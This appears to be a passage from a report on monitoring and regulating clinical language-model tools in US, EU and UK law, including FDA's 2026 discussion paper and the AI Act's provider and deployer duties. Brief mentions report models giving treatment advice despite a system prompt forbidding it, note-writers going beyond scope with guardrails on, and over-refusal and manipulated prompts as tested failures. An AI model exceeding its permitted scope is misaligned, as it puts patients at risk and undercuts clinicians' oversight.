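Pooling audit results across tools makes a rise in errors easier to detect. In a hypothetical example, reviewers check 100 outputs from each of three tools every month, and 2% normally have an omission. If the rate rises to 5% in all three, reviewers should find about five outputs with omissions per tool instead of two. At the normal rate, a single tool would still have five or more about one month in 20, so a manager might reasonably dismiss the result as chance. Across all three tools, reviewers should find about 15 instead of six, and a total that high would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the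 time.

Pooling can also hide a fault. If only the note-writer gets worse, the total rises from six to nine, but chance alone would produce a total of nine or more about 15% of the time. Monitoring each tool separately would give a clearer signal. A hospital can monitor both ways with the same reviews if it records which tool produced each output.

Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses, such as recommending treatment without a clinician in the loop, still need their own monitoring. An assistant that proposes vancomycin doses probably belongs in that group even if a doctor signs the orders, because reviewers miss many errors. The approach is still a proposal. Kellogg and colleagues present no data, and they say that their list of capabilities is incomplete and that nobody has settled how often to check or what error rate should trigger action.

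One suggestion for keeping the work manageable is to have a language model screen the outputs and people review the ones it flags. The screening model also needs auditing. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of such models, calls for audit logs, version tracking and regular retesting, and warns that a model that works well in one hospital may not in another. People should also read a random sample of the outputs that the model did not flag, to find errors it missed.

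### What hospitals do, and what they can afford

Stanford Medicine built ChatEHR, an assistant that uses patients' records to answer questions. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* identifies ChatEHR as the closest published match to Scout, a platform that Duke's health system developed and runs. That 2026 study says that expanding such a tool from a pilot to a whole institution requires planning for training, incident reporting, checks on how staff use it and continued monitoring. It describes who used Scout and for what, but it doesn't reassess whether Scout's answers were right. Measuring usage takes much less work than measuring accuracy, because software can count requests without a clinician reading anything.

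Stanford Medicine Children's Health has a separate internal chatbot, mainly for non-clinical staff, who have used it about 350,000 times. Arnett reports that 5% of users accounted for half the conversations. About half of a random sample of conversations would therefore come from these heavy users, so a hospital that wants to know what problems beginners have should also sample by user. The organisation trains staff and has so far kept to largely administrative uses. Boston Children's requires new tools to pass validation before wide use and then monitors them.

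These are large academic centres, and they are probably ahead of most hospitals. Noori and colleagues describe systematic evaluation in live use as rare, but neither they nor Kellogg and colleagues estimate how many hospitals monitor their language models. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that most deployed radiology AI lacks robust monitoring. It also shows that a hospital can monitor a closed product from outside by having five independent models read the same brain scans and flagging cases where they disagree with the product.

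Reviewing 299 text outputs a month at five minutes each takes 25 hours, or about $2,500 at the roughly $100 an hour implied by the Hyperscribe figures. For ten tools monitored separately, that is 250 hours a month, the work of about one and a half full-time clinicians. The hospital also has to pay someone to find the cause of each fault, and that person will often need the vendor's logs. Kellogg and colleagues advise hospitals to decide in advance who diagnoses a fault, who can take a tool offline and who has to be told. They also want staff to practise important tasks without AI, because a hospital can't safely switch off a tool if nobody remembers how to do the work. None of this covers prompts that employees write for themselves and never report.

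For small hospitals, Kellogg and colleagues propose a "lite" version with basic safety filters and people reading a simple sample of summaries. Even that may find little, because a hospital that reviews 25 notes a month needs a year to reach 299. The vendor may well have changed the model more than once by then, so the sample would mix several versions.

Twelve such hospitals could reach the same total in a month if they used the same version of the product and agreed on what counts as an error. They would need to share only their counts and descriptions of the faults, not patients' records. Kellogg and colleagues call this a monitoring commons and want regulators, insurers and industry to support it. The vendor is best placed to organise one because it already serves all the hospitals and knows which version each runs. However, the Pieces case is a good reason for the hospitals to do the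 counting themselves.

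## What do United States regulators ask of vendors and hospitals?

Most of the auditing that hospitals and vendors do is voluntary. What US law requires depends largely on whether the product is a medical device. Manufacturers of medical devices have to meet FDA's requirements. For other products, which probably include most note-writing tools, the duties are lighter and fall mainly on hospitals and the companies that sell record systems.

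### When software counts as a medical device

Under federal law, software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software, in what is now section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The exclusions cover administrative software and some software that stores or displays patient records. Decision support is also excluded, but only if it meets four conditions:

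1. It doesn't analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's results or a guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) explains that the guidance describes some functions that may fall outside the legal definition of a device and others for which FDA may use enforcement discretion. Enforcement discretion is less secure for a vendor, because the product is still a device and FDA can later decide to enforce the requirements. Enforcement discretion covers software that gives a single recommendation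 where only one option is clinically appropriate.

A vendor has a good case under the fourth condition if its assistant proposes "vancomycin 1,000 mg every 24 hours" and shows the doctor the creatinine result, the clearance calculation and the hospital's dosing table. The case is much weaker if the assistant shows no calculation. The single-recommendation allowance may not help either. Stony Brook and Montefiore agree on the interval for this patient but not on the dose, so it would be hard to argue that only one order is appropriate.

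The table applies the four conditions to common uses. These are likely positions, and FDA could disagree about a particular product.

| Use | Likely position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a recorded visit into a note | Outside | It records care and doesn't recommend any |
| Summarising a chart | Outside if it only condenses the record | Ranking diagnoses or proposing treatment would make it decision support |
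| Drafting a reply for a clinician to send | Depends on the content | An appointment reply is administrative, but treatment advice is decision support |
| Proposing a dose to a doctor | Outside if it meets all four conditions | The doctor must be able to check the basis |
| Drafting a report from an X-ray | Device | It analyses an image |
| Telling a patient how to change an insulin dose | Device | The user is not a professional |

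According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA gave Breakthrough Device designation in 2026 to Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, which both draft preliminary radiology reports for a doctor to review. The designation helps with development and FDA review, but it doesn't allow a company to sell the product.

Sources disagree on whether any regulated device that uses generative AI has reached the market. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that no marketed device uses generative AI in a regulated way. But *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, points to UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician. The sources may disagree because MedTech Dive counts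 devices on sale, while Innolitics counts devices that FDA has cleared. UpDoc's design suggests that a vendor can make FDA review easier by having ordinary software, not the language model, control the clinical decision.

A product can become a medical device under the legal definition without any change to its model. Legal 500 warns that one new feature or marketing claim can change whether the definition applies. For example, a note-writing company that starts to advertise antibiotic suggestions is selling decision support. To stay outside the definition, a vendor needs a clear statement of intended use, an interface that shows the basis for recommendations, and test results showing that the product stays within that use, all of which the vendor itself holds. A system prompt that forbids treatment advice is poor evidence by itself, because the models in Weissman and colleagues' tests readily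 gave such advice despite one.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It contains 26 questions, and FDA took comments until 19 October. The paper is neither guidance nor a rule. FDA states that the paper doesn't propose policy changes or set out what evidence companies should submit. FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

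FDA's discussion paper is not binding, so vendors cannot violate it and hospitals cannot demand that vendors comply with it. Lawyers disagree about how much of it FDA could adopt under current law. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas for testing before release fit existing processes, but those for monitoring after release may need new authority. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the whole approach would almost certainly need changes to statute.

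FDA is unlikely to issue guidance soon. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued the main guidance documents years later. In the meantime, policy developed through FDA's decisions on individual products.

The paper also doesn't settle which functions are devices. FDA acknowledges that some or all of the generative AI functions now used in healthcare may lie outside its focus, and Covington notes that the paper doesn't identify which ones. Everything below about testing and monitoring would therefore apply only to products that are already devices.

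### Risk by activity and consequence

FDA's proposed framework rates risk by how independently the software acts, on four levels, and by the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The vancomycin assistant could be at any of the four levels of independence, depending on how the vendor builds it.

| Activity | Version of the vancomycin assistant |
|---|---|
| Gives non-directive information | Shows the man's clearance |
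| Gives information that directs action | Tells the doctor to give a dose every 24 hours |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Prepares the order and submits it when the doctor approves |
| Acts fully autonomously | Submits the order itself |

An error would have serious consequences in all four versions. By contrast, Innolitics reports that FDA places advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care, or on how to adjust basal insulin, ranks high even though it is only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

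FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the risk. It would also look at whole conversations, because a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions. It would count sending too many or too few patients to the emergency department as harm. Patient-facing functions might rank as higher risk because patients are less able to spot an error. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that FDA raises a similar question about tools used by generalists instead of specialists.

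Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, an international standard for device risk, which considers both the probability and the severity of harm. In those terms, supervision lowers the probability of harm by an amount that depends on how many errors the supervisor catches. If she misses two in three, as the physicians in Biro's simulation did, a supervised assistant is safer than an autonomous one, but by much less than its place on the grid implies. A manufacturer that relies on a doctor's approval should therefore have to show how well doctors perform with that product.

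Covington points out that the FDA also doesn't say how much scrutiny products in each region of the grid would get, or how the regions relate to the existing device classes I, II and III.

### Testing a product as if it were a clinician

FDA proposes to examine these products roughly as medical boards examine doctors, who qualify without facing every possible case, because nobody can test every sentence a doctor might type. The first stage, benchmarking, tests the product on large sets of prepared cases, without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a manufacturer would choose according to the product's use and risk. The last column of the table gives the controls most likely to improve each result.

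| Element | What the tests would look for | Controls that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Late, missing or excessive escalation | Training; handoff to a clinician |
| Staying in scope | Manipulated prompts, drift in long chats, over-refusal | System prompt; permitted actions |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence on disputed or outdated points | Training; comparison of repeated answers |
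| Clinical knowledge | Errors on guidelines, interactions and special groups | Training; retrieved guidelines |
| Gathering information | Missing questions, conclusions reached too early | Training; required fields |
| Calculation | Wrong kidney-based doses or unit conversions | Ordinary code; dosing tables |
| Communication | Unclear or coercive language, automation bias | Training; interface design |
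| Consistency | Different answers to repeated or reworded questions | Fixed model version and settings |
| Patient groups | Worse results by dialect, accent or literacy | Training data; results split by group |
| Acting through tools | Unnoticed tool errors, no human check before irreversible steps | Permitted actions; required approval |

The manufacturer controls most of what the last column lists, even if another company trained the model. FDA wants the tests to cover "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", so a foundation model's exam scores wouldn't be enough. Evidence that fine-tuning and filters can each change a model's safety a great deal supports this approach. The calculation tests should catch a model that tends to order vancomycin every 8 hours for patients with poor kidney function, and repeated runs should catch one that does so only occasionally.

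FDA identifies weaknesses in public benchmarks: a model may have seen the questions in training, the leading models may all score near the maximum already, and the cases may not resemble real patients. FDA also wants the people who judge the answers to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model developer. The same would apply to a language model used as a judge. Hyperscribe's evaluation would probably not be independent enough, since the vendor designed the scoring and paid for the study, although Hyperscribe writes notes and may not be a device.

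The second stage, clinical confirmation, would use real or realistic clinical conditions. The five methods expose patients to progressively more risk:

- running the product on past patients' data, as the researchers did with TDM-AID
- shadow deployment, in which the product runs during live care but staff can't see its output
- consultations with trained actors, as in the first AMIE study
- review by clinicians of the product's work on real cases
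- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

The FDA says that not every device would need the last of these. When there is no single right answer, it suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. The choice matters because most doctors in Biro's simulation missed most of the planted errors, so a product could do as well as the median doctor and still miss most of them.

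Lenz objects that the two stages are mostly new names for verification and validation, which manufacturers already have to carry out. She also thinks FDA has skipped the earlier question of how a company should specify what a product with variable outputs is supposed to do. Without that specification, a manufacturer has no firm basis for setting a passing score.

### Monitoring in exchange for less testing

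FDA is considering whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if the manufacturer monitored the product more closely afterwards. The manufacturer might rerun the original benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and look for gradual declines in performance. FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of the supervising.

Innolitics argues for this exchange because a study before release examines one version of the product at one time, while monitoring continues as the model and the patients change. It adds that the cost of such a study can bankrupt a small company before it has any sales. Innolitics had earlier proposed rerunning tests every night to detect unannounced changes to a cloud model. The argument is strong, but Innolitics has a financial interest in it because it sells this kind of work to manufacturers.

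Rare, severe errors are hard to find by reviewing a sample of outputs. Suppose a product makes a severe error in 1 output in 1,000 and writes 10,000 outputs a month, of which clinicians review 100. They would need about 30 months to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one severe error, and by then the product would have made about 300. A shadow deployment would need the same 3,000 or so reviews, but no patient would receive the outputs. Rerunning the benchmark every night takes few resources and helps detect sudden changes, but it tests only the cases in the benchmark.

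So the exchange makes most sense where an error does little harm or someone reliably catches it. FDA would have good reason to require the testing first for an assistant that prescribes vancomycin. Lenz adds that earlier FDA guidance already allowed some questions about effectiveness to wait until after release, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

A manufacturer also has to know when its product has changed. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists ways this can happen, including changes to prompts, the document retrieval method, guardrails and the user interface. Any of these could make the original test results out of date. FDA can already approve certain future changes in advance, along with how the manufacturer will test them, through a predetermined change control plan. A hospital that can edit the system prompt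 or a filter's threshold should ask whether the manufacturer's tests still apply after an edit.

### The company behind the model

A foundation-model developer can change a medical product by updating the underlying model, without telling the product's manufacturer. Under FDA's approach, the manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device. Covington reports that FDA asks which contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to such updates. Obvious options are advance notice of a change and the fixed model versions that Busch recommends. The developer would have to agree to either one, and a small vendor may not have the bargaining power to get that agreement.

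FDA also suggests a voluntary file, the Foundation Model Device Master File. A foundation model's developer would give FDA confidential information about the model, and a device manufacturer could refer to it with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the file would cover the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, benchmark results by patient group, its guardrails, commitments to announce updates, and whether audit logs are available.

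This could help FDA assess a product whose manufacturer can't inspect the model's weights, but it would help others less. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its device is safe and effective. A hospital would have no obvious right to read the file. FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose this information. A developer with many other customers can decline to take part, and the manufacturer is still responsible if it does.

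### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for these devices' safety and performance. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

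The American Hospital Association (AHA) filed its recommendations on 19 October. In December 2025, it had replied to an earlier FDA request about AI devices in general, suggesting that FDA could require manufacturers to monitor their devices. This could range from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, depending on the device's classification. In the same letter, AHA criticised FDA's system for reporting problems because its categories of malfunction, injury and death don't fit well when a model slowly becomes less accurate. It proposed adding fields for an algorithm's stability and for differences between the training data and current patients.

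AHA's proposed requirement on device manufacturers wouldn't cover most note-writing or summary tools, which are the language-model products hospitals use most. Hospitals would have to obtain monitoring for those tools through their contracts.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) gives a view closer to industry's. The Chamber's members include device makers, foundation-model providers and health systems, so the letter is a compromise and doesn't show what any one developer wants. The Chamber supports using the two axes to plan risk controls and evidence, but not as a new classification system. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, since two manufacturers could describe similar products differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design around the categories instead of the risk.

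In its letter, the Chamber objects to treating patient-facing tools as riskier by default. It argues that a tool that raises topics for a patient's next visit is safer than one that tells her to change her medication today. That distinction is sensible and fits the AMIE clinic study, in which patients saw a doctor after the chat, but it doesn't show that a consumer chatbot is safe for a user who has no appointment. The Chamber also prefers tests of specific tasks to claims of general "competency", and asks the FDA for examples of when a shadow deployment would be sufficient evidence.

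The 2025 comments, which concerned AI devices more broadly, show the clearest division over who should monitor. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies wanted FDA to use its existing rules. The first two positions are compatible, and the dispute with industry is about whether there should be new requirements. The technology trade group CTA had separately told FDA that there were few established protocols for who should monitor generative AI tools after deployment, or how.

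The providers have the better argument where the fault is in the model, the prompt or a filter, because a hospital usually can't see or repair these. But the manufacturer can't see whether the man received the vancomycin order, or what his blood level was two days later. Useful monitoring needs both sets of records, so the most workable rule would make the manufacturer responsible for analysing failures and require hospitals to report outcomes to it. The American Medical Association's non-binding framework of October 2026 takes a similar approach. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, by Kallur, describes it as assigning accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

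Rick Abramson, who directs FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, told the news outlet STAT that the agency is working toward "formal policy guidance", with both a broad document and narrower ones on particular topics. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a discussion draft by Senator Bill Cassidy, the PATIENT AI Act, which would specify which AI products FDA oversees and which the federal health-IT office, ONC, oversees. It would also let FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. The draft is open for comment until 1 December 2026 and imposes no duties.

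### Duties outside device law

The main federal duty on hospitals comes from civil rights law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under that section covers tools that support clinical decisions, whether or not they are medical devices. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These duties took effect in May 2025.

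The vancomycin assistant, for example, would use the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which includes the patient's age and a separate adjustment for women. The rule doesn't forbid this, and removing age would make the dose less accurate. But the hospital should know that the tool uses these inputs and should check whether its errors are more common in some groups. This is harder with a language model than with a formula, because a chart extract may mention a patient's ethnicity or disability in free text, and nobody can easily tell how much that affected the draft.

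A 2024 ONC rule requires companies that sell certified record systems to tell users about the purpose, training data, testing and maintenance of any predictive decision-support tool they supply. A language model can fall under the rule if its output is a recommendation or prediction. The rule doesn't directly bind an independent vendor whose product the hospital buys separately. ONC proposed in December 2025 to remove these disclosure requirements, so a hospital would do better to write them into its contracts than to depend on the rule.

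The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. The guidance is voluntary, so hospitals don't lose accreditation for ignoring it, but it could still influence what people regard as normal practice. Its advice on monitoring also applies to tools that write notes or summaries, which the FDA's proposals would mostly leave out.

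| Duty | Force | Control or record that would meet it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that a device is safe and effective | Law, for devices only | Tests of the finished product, with its prompts and filters; records of each change | Manufacturer, which needs the developer's notice of model updates |
| Identify and reduce discrimination | Federal rule | A list of tools and their inputs; error rates by patient group | Hospital has the outcomes; vendor knows the inputs |
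| Explain decision-support tools | Federal rule that ONC has proposed to cut back | A description of the data, tests, limits and updates | Record-system company |
| Monitor quality | Voluntary guidance | Audit log; regular review of a sample; power to switch the tool off | Hospital, with the vendor's prompt and version records |
| Report safety events | Voluntary guidance | The input, the draft, the signed order and what happened to the patient | Vendor and hospital together |

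Only the device duty in this table requires anyone to prove that a product works before patients are exposed to it. A hospital could have a complete list of its tools and a full set of vendor documents and still not know how often its note-writing software records an allergy the patient doesn't have.

### Action by the states

States license doctors, so they have another way to regulate AI that behaves like a doctor. In 2026 Pennsylvania brought a medical-board complaint over a chatbot that allegedly presented itself as a licensed professional. Preventing such claims is simpler than preventing a wrong dose. A company can train its chatbot not to claim a licence, filter such claims from its answers and test for them before release. The company running the chatbot is in charge of all these measures, and no hospital is involved.

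Utah has instead allowed a limited trial. Under an agreement announced in January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic can renew certain existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system can act with less supervision. Runtime enforcement therefore consists of a list of permitted drugs and actions and, during the first stage, a doctor's approval. Doctronic operates both, and the state can end the agreement.

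If the doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. That result would be a reasonable basis for continuing a closely watched trial of routine renewals, but weak evidence for letting the system choose a first dose of vancomycin. Utah's permission covers only state law, so the FDA could still decide that such a product is a device.

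## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom divide the duties?

In the European Union (EU), as in the United States, the heaviest duties apply to medical devices. The EU's AI Act also gives hospitals their own legal duties when they use a high-risk AI system. The United Kingdom has no equivalent law. It regulates some products as devices, and in England two clinical-safety standards also cover products that are not devices.

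### Which products the EU rules cover, and from when

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess software in these classes before it is sold. The AI Act treats an AI device as high-risk if it needs that assessment.

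The vancomycin assistant would almost certainly be high-risk, because it recommends a dose for a particular patient. A tool that only turns a recorded visit into a note probably isn't a medical device, so the high-risk duties usually wouldn't apply to it either.

Those duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Omnibus. Under this law, systems on the AI Act's own list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage, have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI in products that other EU laws already regulate has until 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists medical devices in this second group, so the vancomycin assistant has until August 2028.

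The European Commission wanted to link the start of the duties to the completion of technical standards. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. Manufacturers may therefore have to comply before all the standards are ready.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law that could matter more than the delay. It would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, where the high-risk duties don't apply directly, although the Commission could write similar requirements into device law. The 2028 date stands unless the proposal becomes law. If it does, the hospital's duties would be the least certain to remain, because device law mainly binds manufacturers.

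### What the vendor and the hospital each have to do

The AI Act calls the two main parties the provider and the deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 25*). A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes (Springlex, *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*). Usually the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer, but a doctor with her own practice could be a deployer too.

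| Duty for a high-risk system | Provider, usually the vendor | Deployer, usually the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Build the system to record events automatically, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it |
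| Use (Article 26) | Supply instructions | Follow them, and make sure the input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Monitoring after sale (Articles 72 and 26) | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Watch the system as the instructions describe, and pass relevant findings to the provider |

The logging duty in Article 12 would give an investigator limited help. It requires a record of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't list what the record must contain for a medical product. A vendor could arguably comply with a log that shows when the assistant wrote a draft but not which creatinine result it used. Each party also keeps only the logs it controls, so the hospital needs a contract that gives it access to the vendor's prompt and version records.

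Article 14 names automation bias and requires the system to enable its overseers to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Awareness is a weak protection, though, since wrong advice lowered the scores of even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. A hospital could formally meet much of the oversight duty by training its doctors, and most of them could still miss the 8-hour vancomycin order.

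### When a hospital becomes the provider

Hospitals often adjust the products they buy, and some adjustments transfer the provider's duties to them. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, makes a hospital the provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
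- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is "substantial" if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. CERRE reports that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, was still drafting guidelines on this test in June 2026. The answers below are therefore likely but not legally settled.

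Suppose the vancomycin assistant has a filter that holds back an order when its risk score passes 0.5. The vendor lets hospitals set the threshold anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and has tested that whole range. A hospital that raises it to 0.7 has made a change the vendor planned for, so it remains the deployer. If the hospital's engineers find a way to switch the filter off, more wrong dosing intervals will reach doctors. The hospital has then probably become the provider, because the vendor never assessed that change and it affects accuracy, which the AI Act requires.

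A hospital can safely change a note-writing tool's system prompt to put allergies at the top of each note. But if the hospital adds "suggest an antibiotic and dose when the doctor mentions an infection", it turns a documentation tool into decision support. The result is probably a high-risk device, and the hospital is its provider.

**Fine-tuning the model.** Fine-tuning a high-risk system on the hospital's own records can weaken its safety training, as some of the MEDHARM results showed. This is the clearest of these cases for treating the hospital as the provider, unless the vendor planned and assessed that fine-tuning in advance.

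Fine-tuning also raises the question of who counts as the provider of the underlying foundation model, which the AI Act calls a general-purpose AI model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a threshold of one-third of the original training compute, above which the company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. A hospital is very unlikely to reach it. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a hospital that retrained all the same weights would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A hundred thousand notes of 1,000 tokens each come to 100 million tokens, 50,000 times too few. The hospital can therefore become the provider of the clinical system without becoming the provider of the model inside it.

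A hospital that becomes the provider takes on the technical documentation, the formal assessment and the monitoring after sale. The original vendor stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must normally supply technical documents, describe known failures and give the hospital access for testing. The vendor owes none of this help if it clearly specified that no one should turn its product into a high-risk system. The hospital with the rewritten prompt could then have to prove the safety of a product whose workings it can't inspect.

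Device law similarly places the manufacturer's duties on anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modifies it in a way that may affect compliance. A hospital that wants to change a high-risk product would usually do better to ask the vendor to make and assess the change.

The AI Act also covers the company that developed the model. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers that specifies the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. This is stricter than the voluntary file that the FDA has suggested for model developers.

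### Tools a hospital makes for itself

The Medical Device Regulation has lighter rules for devices that a health institution makes and uses only in-house. The institution doesn't need a notified body, but the device still has to meet the general safety and performance requirements. The institution must also have a suitable quality management system, publish a declaration about the device, review experience from clinical use and correct faults. It can't transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.

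The hardest condition for a hospital making its own vancomycin assistant may be that it must show that no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at an appropriate level of performance. Dosing software is already on sale, so a hospital that simply prefers its own assistant, or wants a cheaper one, would have a weak case.

A hospital that meets the conditions for in-house devices may avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties, because an in-house device doesn't need the independent assessment that makes a device high-risk. A hospital that builds an assistant from scratch could therefore have fewer duties under the Act than one that modifies a tested commercial product, even though it does more of the technical work.

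### England's paired safety standards

In England, the division starts with two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT products and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy them. Both manufacturers and deploying organisations need a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, a hazard log listing what could go wrong, and a safety case to justify accepting the remaining risk.

NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, applies the pair to note-writing tools in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. Under the guidance, safety requirements apply to every digital product the service uses, whether or not it is a medical device.

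Suppose a doctor says "vancomycin every 24 hours" during a recorded ward round and the tool writes "every 8 hours". The two standards would divide the work roughly like this:

1. Under DCB0129, the supplier lists a wrong dosing interval as a hazard, with its possible causes. It adds a control, such as software that compares every dose in the note with the transcript.
2. The supplier gives the hospital its safety case, including the risk that remains.
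3. Under DCB0160, the hospital's safety officer adds local hazards. The ward may be noisy, or the hospital may have linked the tool to its prescribing system, so that a wrong interval could become an order.
4. The hospital adds its own controls. It trains staff, requires the doctor to approve each note, and decides how to report errors.
5. After launch, the hospital audits notes and incidents. NHS England wants it to collect and analyse this data independently of the manufacturer.

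This arrangement is useful because it requires the supplier to state which risks it leaves to the hospital. If the supplier's main control is the doctor's review, the hospital's officer can ask for evidence that doctors notice wrong intervals. Without that evidence, the supplier's and the hospital's hazard logs could both list a check that misses most errors, as the review in Biro's simulation did.

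There is little outside checking of suppliers. NHS England keeps a registry of them, but suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their evidence is complete. A family doctor's practice may not have anyone who can challenge a supplier's safety case. Under the guidance, such organisations should seek help from their integrated care board, the local body that plans health services. The guidance also limits pilots to four months and doesn't exempt them from the rules.

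### Which note-writing tools are devices in Britain

On 29 July 2026 the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published guidance on tools that write from recorded speech. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples. A tool isn't a device if it only transcribes or summarises a visit, organises what people said, suggests billing or diagnosis codes for conditions they named, or drafts a letter for a clinician to review. It is a device if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself. (The guidance covers Great Britain; Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation.)

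Marketing alone can determine whether a product counts as a medical device. One of the examples works the same way as an ordinary summary tool, but it is a device because its manufacturer advertises that it guides diagnosis and treatment. A disclaimer doesn't prevent a product from being a device if the product or its sales material still offers medical suggestions.

The guidance reversed part of the NHS's earlier approach. A 2025 notice from NHS England had required suppliers on its registry to have a Class I device registration, the lowest class. The Royal College of Physicians objects to the change in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. In BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, critics argue that the change leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess.

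The critics have a point about the burden on doctors, but a Class I registration offered less protection than its name suggests. Manufacturers declare the class themselves, and experts who advised MHRA noted that nobody verifies a product's stated purpose when it enters the market. Losing the duties that follow registration matters more. A device manufacturer has to investigate problems and report serious incidents to the regulator, but device law places no such duty on a supplier whose tool isn't a device.

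### What the AI Airlock found

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's programme for testing how its rules work on real AI products. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, chosen from 51 applications. The most useful results about language models came from TORTUS, a tool that writes notes from recorded visits.

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) states that about 39% of TORTUS's real-world notes went beyond the tool's scope with its guardrails off, and 20% with them on. That is a real improvement, but 20% is still high for a product whose regulatory status depends on its intended purpose.

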